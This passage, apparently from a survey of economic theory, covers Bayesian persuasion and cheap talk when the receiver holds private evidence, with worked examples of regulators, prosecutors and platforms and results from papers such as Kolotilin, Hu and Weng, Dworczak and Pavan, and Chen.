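As depositors' signals become more accurate, those with bad signals become harder to persuade and those with good signals become easier. Eventually the regulator does better by accepting that some depositors with bad signals will run. At *q* = 0.825, a message that persuades both kinds of depositor yields 1.19 stays per solvent bank. If the regulator persuades only depositors with good signals, it can send the message about 4.24 insolvent banks for each solvent one, which yields 1.57 stays per solvent bank.

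The regulator can't use the weaker message for every solvent bank, because there are too few insolvent banks to pair with them. In 1,000 cases, it says "stay only if you have heard good news" for about 100 solvent and 424 insolvent banks. It says "stay whatever you have heard" for the remaining 400 solvent and 76 insolvent banks. It never says "run whatever you have heard".

She now stays 63.3% of the time and earns 0.284, exactly the stand-alone value of her signal. If her signal is good, she stays after either message, so the messages never change what she does. If it is bad, one message persuades her to stay, but it leaves her indifferent between staying and running. A regulator that saw her signal would get her to stay 66.6% of the time, and she would still earn 0.284. Keeping her signal private therefore reduces how often she stays by 3.3 percentage points without increasing what she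 earns.

The regulator switches policy when the two kinds of message yield the same number of stays for each solvent bank:

1 + *y*(1 − *q*)/*q* = *q*(1 + *y*)

With *y* = 0.9, this happens at *q* ≈ 0.715. Below that level, her payoff is 0.45(2*q* − 1)/*q*, which rises with accuracy to 0.271. Just above it, her payoff falls to the stand-alone value of 0.179. She would need a signal correct about 81% of the time to get back to 0.271.

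This drop can't happen when the regulator sees her signal, because her payoff is then always the stand-alone value. When the signal is hidden, a slightly better-informed friend can reduce her payoff by a third.

*Optimal information disclosure* (Kolotilin, 2018) finds a similar drop in a model of a school that wants an employer to hire its student. One student in five is good, and the employer hires if the student is at least as likely to be good as bad. The school chooses how to grade, and the employer also holds an interview whose result the school can't see. If the interview is right less than about 70.7% of the time (exactly 1/√2), the school makes good grades reliable enough to persuade an employer even after a bad interview. An employer who gains 1 from a good hire and loses 1 from a bad one earns up to 0.117. If the interview is slightly more accurate, the school gives good grades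 to many more bad students and persuades only employers whose interview went well, and the employer's payoff falls to zero.

As interview accuracy rises from 70.7% to 80%, the hiring rate for the school's students rises from 28% to 32%. In this range, the school relies on good interviews to get its students hired, and greater accuracy makes a good interview more convincing. Kolotilin suggests that employers may benefit from unreliable job interviews, because they give schools a reason to grade more informatively.

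### The equivalence theorem

The depositor faces two states and chooses between two actions. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, proved that asking also gains the advisor nothing when there are many states. In their model, the decision-maker chooses whether to act. Acting earns her ω − *r*, where the state ω is a number between 0 and 1 and her type *r* is a private cost. The advisor wants her to act and may also care about her payoff. Her type is independent of the state, so it describes her preferences and gives her no information about ω.

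The advisor could ask the decision-maker for her type, *r*, and offer a different message policy for each answer. If she follows the recommendations of a given policy, her average payoff is a fixed amount minus *r* times the probability that she acts, which is a straight line when plotted against *r*. Each type picks the policy that is best for her, so the payoff across types follows whichever line is highest. The resulting curve is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and it must lie between her payoffs with no information and with full information.

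Kolotilin and colleagues show that a single policy can produce any curve that meets these conditions. The slope of the curve at *r* gives the probability that a decision-maker with cost *r* acts. She acts when the message raises the expected state above *r*, so the slopes determine how often each expected state must arise. Blackwell proved that some message policy produces these expectations if they are less spread out, in a precise sense, than the state itself, which is guaranteed when the curve stays below the full-information payoff. The advisor's payoff depends only on how often each type acts and how much that type earns, so the advisor does equally well with the single policy.

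Private preferences can protect a decision-maker better than the depositor's signal did. Suppose a product's quality ω and a customer's cost *r* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the seller knows the customer's cost, it says nothing when that cost is below one half, because she would buy anyway. It tells any other customer to buy when the quality is above 2*r* − 1, which leaves her indifferent. The seller makes a sale 75% of the time, and the customer earns 1/8 on average.

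If the seller doesn't know the customer's cost, it can't influence its average sales. After a message that puts expected quality at 0.6, the 60% of customers with costs below 0.6 buy. The probability of a sale therefore equals the expected quality, which must average one half by Bayes's rule. A seller that cares even slightly about the customer's payoff then tells her everything, and she earns 1/6, the most that any information could give her.

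This result depends on costs being evenly spread. If they cluster around a middle value, as in a normal distribution, the advisor does best by reporting the exact state when it is below some cutoff and otherwise saying only that it is above the cutoff. Kolotilin and colleagues apply this to a government that wants public support and decides which media outlets to allow. Its best policy is to allow outlets that are sufficiently loyal and ban the rest. It censors less when citizens become more reluctant to support it, because it needs to reveal more bad news to make the good news convincing.

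### Nested intervals

The theorem covers private preferences, but a friend's remark about a bank is evidence about the state. In *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, Guo and Shmaya (2019) studied private evidence with many possible states. They assumed that a higher state makes a more optimistic signal more likely, and that the advisor only wants the decision-maker to accept.

In their example, an online platform sells a product whose quality *s* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A customer gains *s* − 3/4 by buying. If she had no evidence, the platform would tell her only whether the quality was above one half, and she would buy if it was. Now suppose she gets an optimistic signal with probability *s* and a pessimistic one otherwise.

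The platform's best policy has three messages. If quality is between about 0.66 and 0.88, the platform sends a message that persuades her whatever her signal. If quality is between 0.45 and 0.66, or above 0.88, it sends a message that persuades her only if her signal is optimistic. Below 0.45, it sends a message that persuades nobody. She therefore buys with a pessimistic signal when quality is between about 0.66 and 0.88, and with an optimistic one whenever it is above 0.45. The first interval lies inside the second, so Guo and Shmaya call them nested.

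The platform doesn't use its strongest recommendation for its best products. A very good product usually produces an optimistic signal, so the platform loses few sales by leaving the customer to rely on her own evidence. It can then send the same weaker message for the best products and some poor ones, and the best products make that message credible. The strongest recommendation includes products with quality just below 3/4 because the customer loses little by buying them, so she will accept more of them.

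The platform makes a sale 45% of the time. If it could see her signal, it would make a sale 48% of the time and she would earn nothing on average. Hiding the signal earns her about 0.004, compared with 0.031 under full disclosure. This small gain comes from the middle range, where the message has to persuade a pessimistic customer and therefore gives an optimistic one a positive expected payoff. If the platform had to lead both kinds of customer to the same choice every time, it would recommend only products above 0.625 and make a sale 37.5% of the time. Guo and Shmaya show for a family of such examples that the best policy always leads customers to the same choice when their evidence is weak, but sometimes leads them to different choices when it is strong.

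Asking doesn't improve the platform's best result, but it allows outcomes that a single policy can't produce. In another of their examples, the quality is −1,000, 1 or 10, and the customer's payoff equals the quality. An advisor that asks could recommend the product to optimists only when its quality is 10 and to pessimists only when it is 1. Each customer would follow the recommendation because she would see only her own. If she could see both, she would buy whenever either was positive, since a positive recommendation of either kind rules out a quality of −1,000. The advisor wouldn't choose this policy because it produces fewer purchases than the best single policy, but someone with different aims might.

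Guo, Hao and Shi (2025), in *Optimal discriminatory disclosure*, found that nested intervals also appear when the seller can set prices. Their seller offers two types of buyer different combinations of prices and information, and the result holds under some regularity conditions.

### When asking helps the advisor

Asking can help once the decision-maker has more than two actions. Suppose the depositor can also leave half her money in the bank. If the regulator asks about her signal and she reports good news, she may hear only "leave it all". If it doesn't ask, its message has to cover both signals, so she also learns what it would have told her after bad news. "Leave it all whatever you have heard" reassures her more than "leave it all if you have heard good news, otherwise run", and after the second message she might prefer to leave only half. The regulator can prevent this by asking, because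 she then hears "leave it all" in both situations and can't tell them apart. Bergemann and Morris show that in a problem of this kind, a regulator that sees the signal can bring about more outcomes than one that asks, which can bring about more than one that does neither.

In a supplement to their paper, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) give an example in which the advisor's payoff also rises. A decision-maker can take no action, a small action or a large one, and the advisor cares only about the large one. For example, a broker might sell a fund to eager and cautious savers, who can buy nothing, a little or a lot. The broker offers two reports. One has a top rating just reliable enough to persuade a cautious saver to buy a lot. The other gives the top rating slightly more often but also shows when a small purchase would suit an eager saver.

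Eager savers choose the second report because the extra detail helps them more than the inflated rating hurts them. Cautious savers have no use for the detail, so they are content with the first. The broker therefore makes more large sales to eager savers without losing any to cautious ones. It couldn't do this with a single report, because cautious savers would no longer buy a lot after an inflated top rating. The supplement also shows that asking can help even when there are only two actions, if there are at least three states and payoffs aren't linear in the state.

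Candogan and Strack (2021), in *Optimal Disclosure of Information to Privately Informed Agents*, worked out the seller's best policy for customers who can buy zero, one or two units and whose taste for the product is low, medium or high. The intervals are no longer nested. For qualities between 0.79 and 0.83, low-taste and high-taste customers buy two units while medium-taste customers buy one. Low-taste customers buy nothing when quality is highest. The seller groups the highest-quality products with very poor ones in the messages for low-taste customers, which makes those messages less useful to a high-taste customer who pretends to have low taste.

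Candogan and Strack also calculated how much an advisor can lose by not asking. With *n* types, an advisor whose payoff is never negative can always get at least 1/*n* of its best result by giving everyone the messages designed for the type that contributes most to that result. In some problems it can get no more than this. In their example, the decision-makers have identical preferences, but the advisor wants each type to do something different. If everyone gets the same messages, they all respond in the same way, so at most one type does what the advisor wants. An advisor that asks can get every type to do what it wants by designing the messages so that every answer is worth the same to the decision-maker, which leaves her no reason to lie.

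## Theory: an advisor who does not know what the evidence could be

So far the regulator has known how accurate the depositor's signal is, even when it couldn't see the signal. In practice it may not know whether she has a friend at the bank, reads an online forum or has no source at all. It then can't average over her possible beliefs, because it has no probabilities for them. In models of robust persuasion, the advisor instead uses what economists call the worst-case criterion. It considers every source it thinks possible and judges each message policy by how well it would do if she had the source that is worst for that policy.

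The regulator has some reason for such caution. Its best policy against a depositor with no evidence is to falsely reassure her in 90% of insolvent cases. Hearing "stay" then raises her belief that the bank is solvent from 0.5 to 0.526, the minimum she needs to stay. Suppose she has a friend who can prove solvency for one solvent bank in a hundred. When the friend has no proof, her belief falls to 0.497, and "stay" raises it only to 0.524. She therefore stays only when the friend has proof, which happens in one case in 200, instead of staying 95% of the time.

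### When the source could be anything

*Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Hu and Weng, 2018) proves that an advisor that plans for the worst case and can't rule out any source of private evidence does best by disclosing everything. For example, a depositor might have a friend who always knows whether the bank is solvent. She would then stay 50% of the time whatever the regulator told her, so no policy can guarantee more than 50%. If the regulator discloses everything, the depositor has no use for other evidence and stays exactly 50% of the time. Full disclosure therefore gives the best possible guarantee, and the regulator earns the full 0.45.

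Hu and Weng also show how to find the worst source for any other policy. Under a given policy, the probability that the decision-maker does what the advisor wants depends on her private belief, and can be plotted as a curve. A source spreads her private belief over several values that must average to the prior, and the worst source is the one that gives the lowest average probability. The advisor's guarantee is therefore the value at the prior of the largest convex function that fits under the curve.

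### When her beliefs lie in a known range

An advisor usually knows something about how strong the evidence could be. Hu and Weng represent this as a range from α to β that contains every belief the decision-maker could hold after seeing her own evidence. They solve the problem for the prosecutor and the judge, who convicts if she thinks guilt at least as likely as innocence. The solution depends on a cutoff for the prior probability of guilt:

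π* = (2 − *k*) / (2 + *k*(1 − 2α)/α), where *k* = √[α(1 − β) / ((1 − α)β)]

If the prior is below the cutoff, the prosecutor should act as if the judge held the lowest belief in the range. Suppose the prior is 0.3, as before, and the judge's own evidence could leave her belief anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. The cutoff is then about 0.36, so the prior is below it. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and one in four innocent defendants, which is just enough to persuade a judge whose belief is 0.2. He gets 47.5 convictions per hundred defendants whatever the source of her evidence, compared with 60 if he knew she had no evidence and 30 under full disclosure.

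If the prior is above the cutoff, the prosecutor does better by giving up on the most sceptical judges. When the judge's belief can range from 0.05 to 0.35, the cutoff is about 0.22. An investigation that could persuade a judge whose belief is 0.05 would guarantee only 33.7 convictions in a hundred. But the judge's beliefs must average to the prior of 0.3, so she can't often be near 0.05. The prosecutor therefore uses results of many different strengths, none of which would persuade a judge whose belief is below about 0.14, and guarantees himself 41.3 convictions in a hundred.

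When the range is very narrow, the advisor does almost as well as it would against someone with no evidence, but it has to change its policy. If the depositor's private belief could be anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51, the policy designed for a depositor with no evidence might fail completely. The regulator can ensure that she still stays 93.2% of the time by cutting its false reassurances from 90% of insolvent cases to 86.5%. Hu and Weng prove that such a small adjustment works in general if every action the decision-maker might take is the single best one at some belief. It can fail if the advisor wants an action that she would consider only at one exact belief, because the slightest private evidence moves her away from that belief.

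Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, found much the same for an advisor that is slightly unsure what the decision-maker wants. Except in special cases, the advisor's loss approaches zero as its uncertainty does. The decision-maker therefore gets little protection when the advisor is only slightly unsure of her evidence or her preferences.

### Preparing for the worst and hoping for the best

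Several policies can have the same guarantee. Dworczak and Pavan (2020), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, argue that the advisor should then choose the one that does best if its guess about the decision-maker's evidence is right. Their outside source can do the advisor more harm than Hu and Weng's because it can respond to the advisor's message, as a hostile witness can after hearing the prosecutor.

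In their example, half of all defendants are innocent, a quarter are guilty of a misdemeanour and a quarter of a felony. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least two thirds. Her sentence rises with the probability that a guilty defendant committed a felony, and reaches the maximum when that probability is one half. The prosecutor wants long sentences and guesses that no witness will appear. If sentences run from one year to ten, his main options are these:

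| What the prosecutor reveals | Average sentence with no witness | Average sentence with the most hostile witness |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" for all guilty defendants and half of the innocent ones | 7.5 years | Close to 0 |
| Who is innocent, but not which crime the others committed | 5 years | 2.75 years |
| Everything | 2.75 years | 2.75 years |

The most aggressive policy leaves the judge exactly at her threshold. A witness who identifies a few of the felons makes guilt slightly less likely for everyone else, so the judge acquits the rest. If the prosecutor clears the innocent himself, the judge convicts everyone else whatever the witness tells her. At most, the witness can reveal who committed which crime, which the prosecutor would have done under full disclosure. The prosecutor therefore loses nothing in the worst case by keeping the crimes secret, and he gains 2.25 years if no witness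 appears.

Under Dworczak and Pavan's general rule, the advisor can leave the decision-maker unsure between states only if, at every belief she could hold about those states, the advisor does at least as well as it would by revealing which one is true. The regulator fails this test because the depositor always runs at a belief of 0.4, whereas she would stay 40% of the time if she learned the truth. Since the example has only two states, the regulator has to disclose everything.

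### Unknown priors

A decision-maker may also start from a different prior. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, studies a prosecutor who must collect evidence before learning which judge will hear the case. He knows only that the judge's prior gives each state at least a certain probability. With two states, the lowest possible prior is always the worst for him, so he designs his policy for that prior.

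With more states, the worst prior depends on the policy. In one of Kosterina's examples, the state is 0, 1 or 2, and the judge acts as the prosecutor wants if she expects a value of at least 1.6. Her prior puts half its weight on state 2 and the other half on either state 0 or state 1, but the prosecutor doesn't know which. If he always recommended action in state 1, he would fail to persuade a judge who gives that state half the weight, and the same goes for state 0. He therefore always recommends action in state 2, but only two thirds of the time in state 1 and a quarter of the time in state 0.

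The more ignorant the prosecutor is, the more he hedges. He makes each unjustified recommendation less often, which helps the judge, but he makes such recommendations in more states, which can hurt her. She might then convict some completely innocent defendants whom she would always have acquitted had the prosecutor known her prior. Kosterina shows that either effect can outweigh the other, so more ignorance can leave both the prosecutor and the judge worse off. The judge still does better with an ignorant prosecutor than with one who knows her prior exactly, and she gets her ideal outcome as his ignorance becomes almost total.

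If the advisor knows nothing about the judge's beliefs, however, the worst-case criterion gives him no guidance. The judge might be certain of innocence, in which case no evidence would persuade her, so every policy guarantees him zero and he has no particular reason to be honest. This problem doesn't arise when only the source of her evidence is unknown, because the beliefs it produces must still average to a prior that the advisor knows.

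An advisor can narrow down the prior from other people's past choices. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), a new prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors were as aggressive as possible, half of the convicted and none of the acquitted were guilty, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. If earlier prosecutors tried to avoid convictions, all of the convicted and half of the acquitted were guilty, so 70% of all defendants were guilty. The new prosecutor plans for the 20% case by incriminating all guilty defendants and a quarter of the innocent ones, which guarantees him at least the 40% conviction rate he observed. He can work this out without seeing any of the earlier prosecutors' messages or learning anything about the particular judge.

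Rosenthal finds that this doesn't hold for problems with two actions and more than two states. Many priors then fit the data, and no single one is the worst for every policy. The advisor can't be sure of doing as well as its predecessors unless it learns more about how common each state is.

### Judging a policy by regret

The worst-case criterion may be too pessimistic, because it can lead an advisor to prepare for a decision-maker it could hardly have influenced anyway. The advisor can instead minimise regret, the difference between what it gets and what it would have got had it known the decision-maker's type.

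Gradwohl and colleagues give an example in which the worst-case criterion, the more pessimistic of the two, leads to a less honest policy. A job candidate, who has a 50% chance of being qualified, chooses who will write her references. A short contract is worth 0.1 to her and a long one is worth 1. The recruiter will consider a long contract only if he is certain she is qualified, and even then he might slightly prefer a short one. A candidate who plans for the worst case assumes that he does. She picks references that get her a short contract two thirds of the time, which is worth about 0.07. If he would in fact have offered a long contract, complete honesty would have earned her 0.5, so her regret is more than 0.4. With completely honest references, her regret is always below 0.1.

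*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) asks how much an advisor needs to know about a decision-maker who either accepts or rejects an offer to keep its regret low. Regret is the gap between the acceptance rate the advisor gets and the rate it would get if it knew her preferences exactly. If it knows nothing about her preferences and there are many states, every policy may have close to the maximum regret. If it knows only how she ranks the states, for example that she prefers higher quality, it can keep its regret to at most 1/*e*, or about 37 percentage points.

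Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025), in *Persuasion without Priors*, tested directly whether uncertainty makes such an advisor more truthful. They describe each decision-maker by the highest rate of false reassurance at which she would still follow the advice, which depends on her prior and her preferences. Applied to a regulator that knows only one bank in ten is solvent, their formulas give the following results:

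| What the regulator knows about the highest rate she would accept | How often it falsely reassures her about an insolvent bank |
|---|---|
| It is exactly 50% | 50% |
| It is between 40% and 60% | 43% |
| It could be anything from 0% to 100% | 59% |

When the regulator is slightly uncertain about the depositor, it becomes more truthful because it doesn't want to lose her altogether. When it knows almost nothing about her, it would have to sacrifice too much to keep the most sceptical depositors. It therefore stops trying to persuade anyone who would accept less than about 30%, and lies more often than it would if it knew she would accept 50%. In Parakhonyak and Sobolev's result, the most ignorant advisor is thus the least honest, which is the reverse of what the worst-case models suggest.

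### How much ignorance and caution honesty requires

An advisor that worries about the worst case may still not worry enough to tell the truth. Dworczak and Pavan also consider an advisor that maximises a weighted average of its payoff in the worst case and its payoff if its guess is right, and show that it behaves like a fully cautious advisor if the weight on the worst case is large enough. Suppose a regulator guesses that the depositor has no evidence. Under full disclosure, she keeps her money in the bank 50% of the time in both cases. Under the old policy, she keeps it there 95% of the time if the guess is right and almost never in the worst case. The regulator therefore discloses everything if it puts more than about 47% of the weight on the worst case, and otherwise returns to the old policy, which falsely reassures her in 90% of the cases where the bank is insolvent. No compromise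 between the two policies does better than both, so a small change in the regulator's caution can move it from full disclosure to advice that is worth nothing to her.

The advisor must also believe that the decision-maker could learn the whole truth no matter what the advisor does. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, point out that some evidence reaches people only when they check what an advisor has told them, so they can't get it if the advisor says nothing. For example, a depositor who gains 1.1 from staying with a solvent bank will stay by default. A regulator that feared she might have a well-informed friend would tell her everything. If it feared only that she might check its statements, it would say nothing and she would always stay.

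Caution can also lead an advisor to reveal less. Dworczak and Pavan found that if the outside source can't respond to the advisor's message, a cautious advisor may withhold information it would otherwise give, because that information would make it easier for the source to produce beliefs that hurt the advisor. In other settings, caution favours openness. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, studied a policymaker, such as a central bank, that cares about public welfare but doesn't know how much it costs people to gather their own information. If full disclosure would be best for at least one possible value of that cost, greater openness always improves the worst case. A policymaker that prepares for the worst may therefore disclose everything, even when it would disclose nothing if it knew the cost.

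The regulator tells the whole truth only if it can't rule out that the depositor's own evidence has left her certain the bank is insolvent. Suppose it learns that her belief in solvency is at least some level α and could be as high as 1. Hu and Weng show that the best policy is then the one designed for a depositor at α. No policy does better against a depositor with that belief, and none makes any difference if she is certain the bank is solvent. The worst source of evidence leaves her with one of these two beliefs, so no other policy has a better guarantee. In the bank example, the regulator can falsely reassure her in a fraction 0.9α/(1 − α) of insolvent cases.

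| Lowest belief in solvency she could hold | False reassurance in insolvent cases | How often she stays | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 55% | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 38.6% | 69.3% | 0.257 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 80% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 (she has no evidence) | 90% | 95% | 0 |

As long as α is correct, the depositor follows every recommendation, so she earns the same whatever her source, even if she has none. With a lower limit of 0.3, a depositor who has heard nothing still earns 0.257, because the regulator must allow for the possibility that she has heard bad news.

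The regulator can raise this limit without finding out what she has heard. If it learns that she has no contacts at the bank and reads only the general press, it might conclude that her belief can't be below 0.4. It would then falsely reassure her in 60% of cases where the bank is insolvent, and she would lose two thirds of the value of full disclosure. With a limit of 0.3, its policy is the same as when it knew her signal was exactly 70% accurate, so learning the accuracy would not change its advice. But if it set the limit too high, at 0.4 when her belief was really 0.3, she would run every time.

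## Theory: an advisor who cannot commit to a message policy

The regulator has so far chosen a message policy in advance and kept to it. Suppose instead that it can't commit, and picks whichever message it prefers after learning the bank's state. A depositor deciding whether to stay or run then learns nothing useful from the message. One message always makes her at least as likely to stay as any other, whatever her signal, so the regulator sends that message about every bank and she ignores it. With a signal that is right 70% of the time, she stays in 50% of cases and gets a payoff of 0.165, whether or not the regulator can see her signal. Hiding the signal therefore no longer helps her, although it raised her payoff to 0.257 when the regulator could commit.

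An advisor that wants the same thing in every state can sometimes influence a decision-maker who has more than two actions. But *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that, apart from special cases, such influence is inefficient: some other outcome would be better for one side and no worse for the other. Cheap talk accomplishes more when the two sides partly share interests, and the decision-maker's own evidence can then change what the advisor is willing to say.

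### Reporting a range

Suppose the depositor now chooses what share of her savings to leave in the bank. The regulator knows the right share for her, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Her loss is the square of the distance between the share she chooses and the right one. The regulator's loss has the same form, but the regulator wants her to leave *b* more than is right for her. This is the standard example of Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk model.

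If she believed exact reports, the regulator would add *b* to each one, so she can't believe them. It can credibly tell her which of several ranges the right share lies in, and she then chooses the midpoint of that range. When the right share is on the boundary between two ranges, the regulator must be indifferent between reporting one or the other, so the share it wants must be halfway between their midpoints. This makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *b* = 0.05, the ranges are 0 to 0.133, 0.133 to 0.467, and 0.467 to 1. Her average loss is 0.0159, compared with 0.0833 without advice.

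The number of ranges falls as interests diverge. Jain and Roy (2026) note in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that three ranges are possible only if *b* is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. Above that, the regulator can tell her nothing. There is also always an equilibrium in which she ignores every message. Economists usually assume that the two sides reach the most informative equilibrium, which both prefer here.

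### Extreme or moderate

In *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information*, Chen (2009) gave the decision-maker a private signal. In her example, *b* is 0.15 and the signal is either good or bad. The probability of a good signal rises steadily from 25% to 75% as the right share goes from 0 to 1.

The regulator may then stop reporting whether the right share is low or high. In one equilibrium, it sends an "extreme" message if the right share is below 0.109 or above 0.905, and a "moderate" message if it is in between. After the extreme message, the depositor leaves 0.276 of her savings if her signal is bad and 0.679 if it is good. After the moderate message, she leaves 0.454 if her signal is bad and 0.56 if it is good.

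The regulator can leave the choice between low and high to her because her signal depends on the state. When the right share is very low, she has probably received a bad signal, so the "extreme" message will probably lead her to choose 0.276, which is close to what the regulator wants. When the right share is very high, she has probably received a good signal, and the same message will probably lead her to choose the high share. When the right share is in the middle, the regulator can't predict her signal, so it prefers the message that keeps her away from both ends. Chen suggests that an estate agent who wants a quick sale might behave like this, telling a homeowner "it is up to you" when an offer is very low or very high and pressing her to accept anything in between.

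The same example also has an equilibrium with an ordinary low-or-high report, divided at 0.183. The table compares her average loss in each case.

| What the depositor has to go on | Her average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0833 |
| Her signal only | 0.0764 |
| A private signal and an "extreme or moderate" report | 0.0726 |
| A private signal and a "low or high" report | 0.0434 |
| No signal, and a "low or high" report | 0.0433 |
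| A signal the regulator can see, and a "low or high" report | 0.0432 |

The decision-maker's private signal is worth something on its own but almost nothing once the regulator advises her, because the regulator's report becomes less informative. If the regulator knows she has a private signal, she does slightly worse than if she had none, and much worse in the "extreme or moderate" equilibrium. A common criterion for choosing among equilibria rules out that equilibrium here, but Chen notes that it doesn't always do so.

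### Telling the advisor first

The last row of the table assumes that the regulator sees her signal. She can't get the same result by telling the regulator what her signal is. If the regulator believes her signal is bad, it divides its low and high reports at 0.132. If it believes her signal is good, it divides them at 0.25, which makes the ranges more even and the reports more useful. When her signal is good, her loss is 0.039 if the regulator believes the signal is good and 0.055 if it believes the signal is bad. When her signal is bad, the losses are 0.031 and 0.048 respectively. She would therefore claim to have a good signal whichever one she had, and the regulator would learn nothing from her claim.

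If the regulator thinks a depositor has received a good signal, it expects her to leave more money in the bank whatever message it sends. It then has less need to persuade her to leave money in, so it is willing to say "low" about more banks. A depositor with a bad signal therefore has reason to pretend it is good. This is the opposite of the lie told to a regulator that can commit, where a depositor with a good signal pretends it is bad to get more warnings.

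Chen proves that honest reporting is impossible if the dividing points don't move too far to the right when the advisor believes the good news. The exact condition is that, at each new dividing point, a decision-maker with a bad signal still prefers the lower of the two neighbouring actions. This condition isn't necessary, since in another of Chen's examples it fails and the decision-maker would still lie. Honest reporting is also impossible if her secret is how far her interests differ from the advisor's, because she would always claim that they were close.

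Chen found one exception, where the decision-maker has three possible signals (bad, neutral and good) and tells the advisor only whether hers is neutral. If it is, the advisor separates the lowest 0.02% of states from the rest, which is almost useless. If it isn't, he reports whether the state is extreme or moderate. That report helps her if her signal is bad or good, but with a neutral signal she would choose about 0.5 after either message. She therefore has a reason to be honest whatever her signal, and she does better on average than if she had said nothing. But this works at a bias of 0.2499 and fails at 0.249, because the report after a neutral signal then becomes useful enough that she would want it whatever her signal.

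In other models she can be honest, but it doesn't help her. Chiba and Hori (2020), in *Two-sided Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a decision-maker and an expert who know about unrelated things. For example, the depositor might know how much money she has and the regulator what share of it she should leave in the bank. The right amount is the product of the two, and the regulator wants her to leave a fixed amount more. The regulator then behaves like an advisor whose bias is

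*b* × E[*s*] / E[*s*²]

where *s* is her savings and the averages reflect what she has told it. If one message produced a smaller bias than the others, she would always send it. In the equilibria that are best for her, all her messages therefore produce the same bias, and Chiba and Hori show that it equals the bias the regulator would have if she had said nothing. With savings equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and *b* = 1/12, she can truthfully say whether her savings are between 3/7 and 6/7. Whatever she says, the regulator reports only whether the right share is above or below one quarter.

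A decision-maker may choose not to prove what her signal is, even when proof would make her claim credible. Chen points out that an advisor who is uncertain about her signal may give an "extreme or moderate" report when he would say nothing useful if he knew the signal was good. She can then gain from his uncertainty whichever signal she has. Miyahara and Sadakane (2020), in *Communication Enhancement through Information Acquisition by Uninformed Player*, found in a three-state model that being able to disclose verifiable signals can't raise her best possible payoff. An advisor who has seen her evidence can predict what she will do after each message, so he in effect chooses for her.

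### Why better evidence makes exaggeration safer

In the examples so far, her evidence has made the advisor less informative. An example from *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) shows why. Suppose the right share is 0, one half or 1, with equal probability, and the regulator wants her to leave the right share plus one third. If she has no evidence, the regulator can credibly tell her when the right share is 0. In that case it wants her to leave one third. If it lied, she would choose 0.75, the average of the two higher values, which is further from one third than 0 is.

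Now she gets a signal that is correct 70% of the time and never off by more than one step. If the right share is 0 and the regulator claims it is higher, her signal is 0 with 70% probability. That signal rules out a right share of 1, so she chooses one half. Otherwise she chooses 0.65. Both choices are closer than 0 to the one third the regulator prefers, so it lies and she can no longer believe it. Her average loss rises from 0.042 to 0.071. The regulator would lie even if it could see her signal, so she can't solve the problem by revealing or hiding what she knows.

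The decision-maker's signal pulls her choice towards the truth, which limits the damage from an exaggerated or vague message. Moreno de Barreda calls this the information effect. There is also an opposing risk effect, because the signal makes the advisor less sure how she will respond. If he dislikes risk, he has a reason to be precise, since she relies less on her own signal after a precise message.

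With squared losses, the information effect is strong enough to stop communication at some biases below 1/4, whatever the signal, and a sufficiently accurate signal can stop it at any bias. In the example with *b* = 0.05, suppose her signal equals the right share plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The regulator's three ranges become 0 to 0.086, 0.086 to 0.39, and 0.39 to 1. The longest range, where she most needs help, is now longer. Her loss is 0.0162, slightly more than the 0.0159 without a signal. She gains from the signal only if the standard deviation is below about 0.17, and below about 0.09 the regulator tells her nothing.

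The decision-maker would sometimes be better off promising not to look for evidence, but the promise would be hard to keep because looking always helps her once she has heard the advice. If evidence is costly and she looks for it only after a vague message, communication can get even worse, because the advisor's vagueness then leads her to do research that helps the advisor too.

The risk effect can dominate if the advisor is much more averse to risk than the decision-maker. When the advisor's loss rises with the sixth power of the distance and hers with the square, a bias of 0.25 no longer prevents communication. If the signal's standard deviation is 0.5, the advisor separates the lowest 1.2% of states from the rest.

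Ishida and Shimizu (2009), in *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver*, describe a more abrupt breakdown. The decision-maker chooses between two actions, and she and the advisor each have a signal about which is right. Both gain 1 if she takes the right action. Each also gets a small bonus if she takes the action they favour, and they favour different actions. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and the advisor's signal is 90% accurate. If she has no signal, he reports his honestly. If her signal is more than about 88% accurate, he can tell her nothing credible. With an 89% accurate signal, she chooses correctly 89% of the time, compared with 90% if she had no signal.

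The advisor's message matters only when the decision-maker's signal disagrees with it. If both signals are about equally accurate, a disagreement leaves the two actions about equally likely to be right, so he loses little by recommending the one he prefers. When her signal is as accurate as his, even the smallest conflict of interest prevents informative communication.

Similar problems arise with public evidence, which the advisor sees too. *Value of public information in sender–receiver games* (Chen, 2012) found that in two classes of games, a more informative public signal doesn't always help the decision-maker, because the advisor may say less. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) tested advisors who could disclose information or stay silent in a laboratory experiment, and found that people could end up less informed with a public signal than without one. The loss was greatest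 when the signal was moderately informative, because it was strong enough to shift beliefs but too noisy to replace what the advisor would have disclosed.

A decision-maker who controls the public evidence can limit this loss. Jain and Roy consider a company that commissions a study of demand before asking a regional manager about local conditions. The manager always wants more capacity than headquarters does, and the gap is wider when demand is high. In their main example, a fully published study lets the manager make five distinctions after news of weak demand and none after news of strong demand. The best study is vaguer and allows four distinctions after one report and two after the other. Headquarters can also keep the raw data private and publish only a summary, which improves the manager's advice without making headquarters' own forecast less accurate.

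### Evidence that makes an advisor say more

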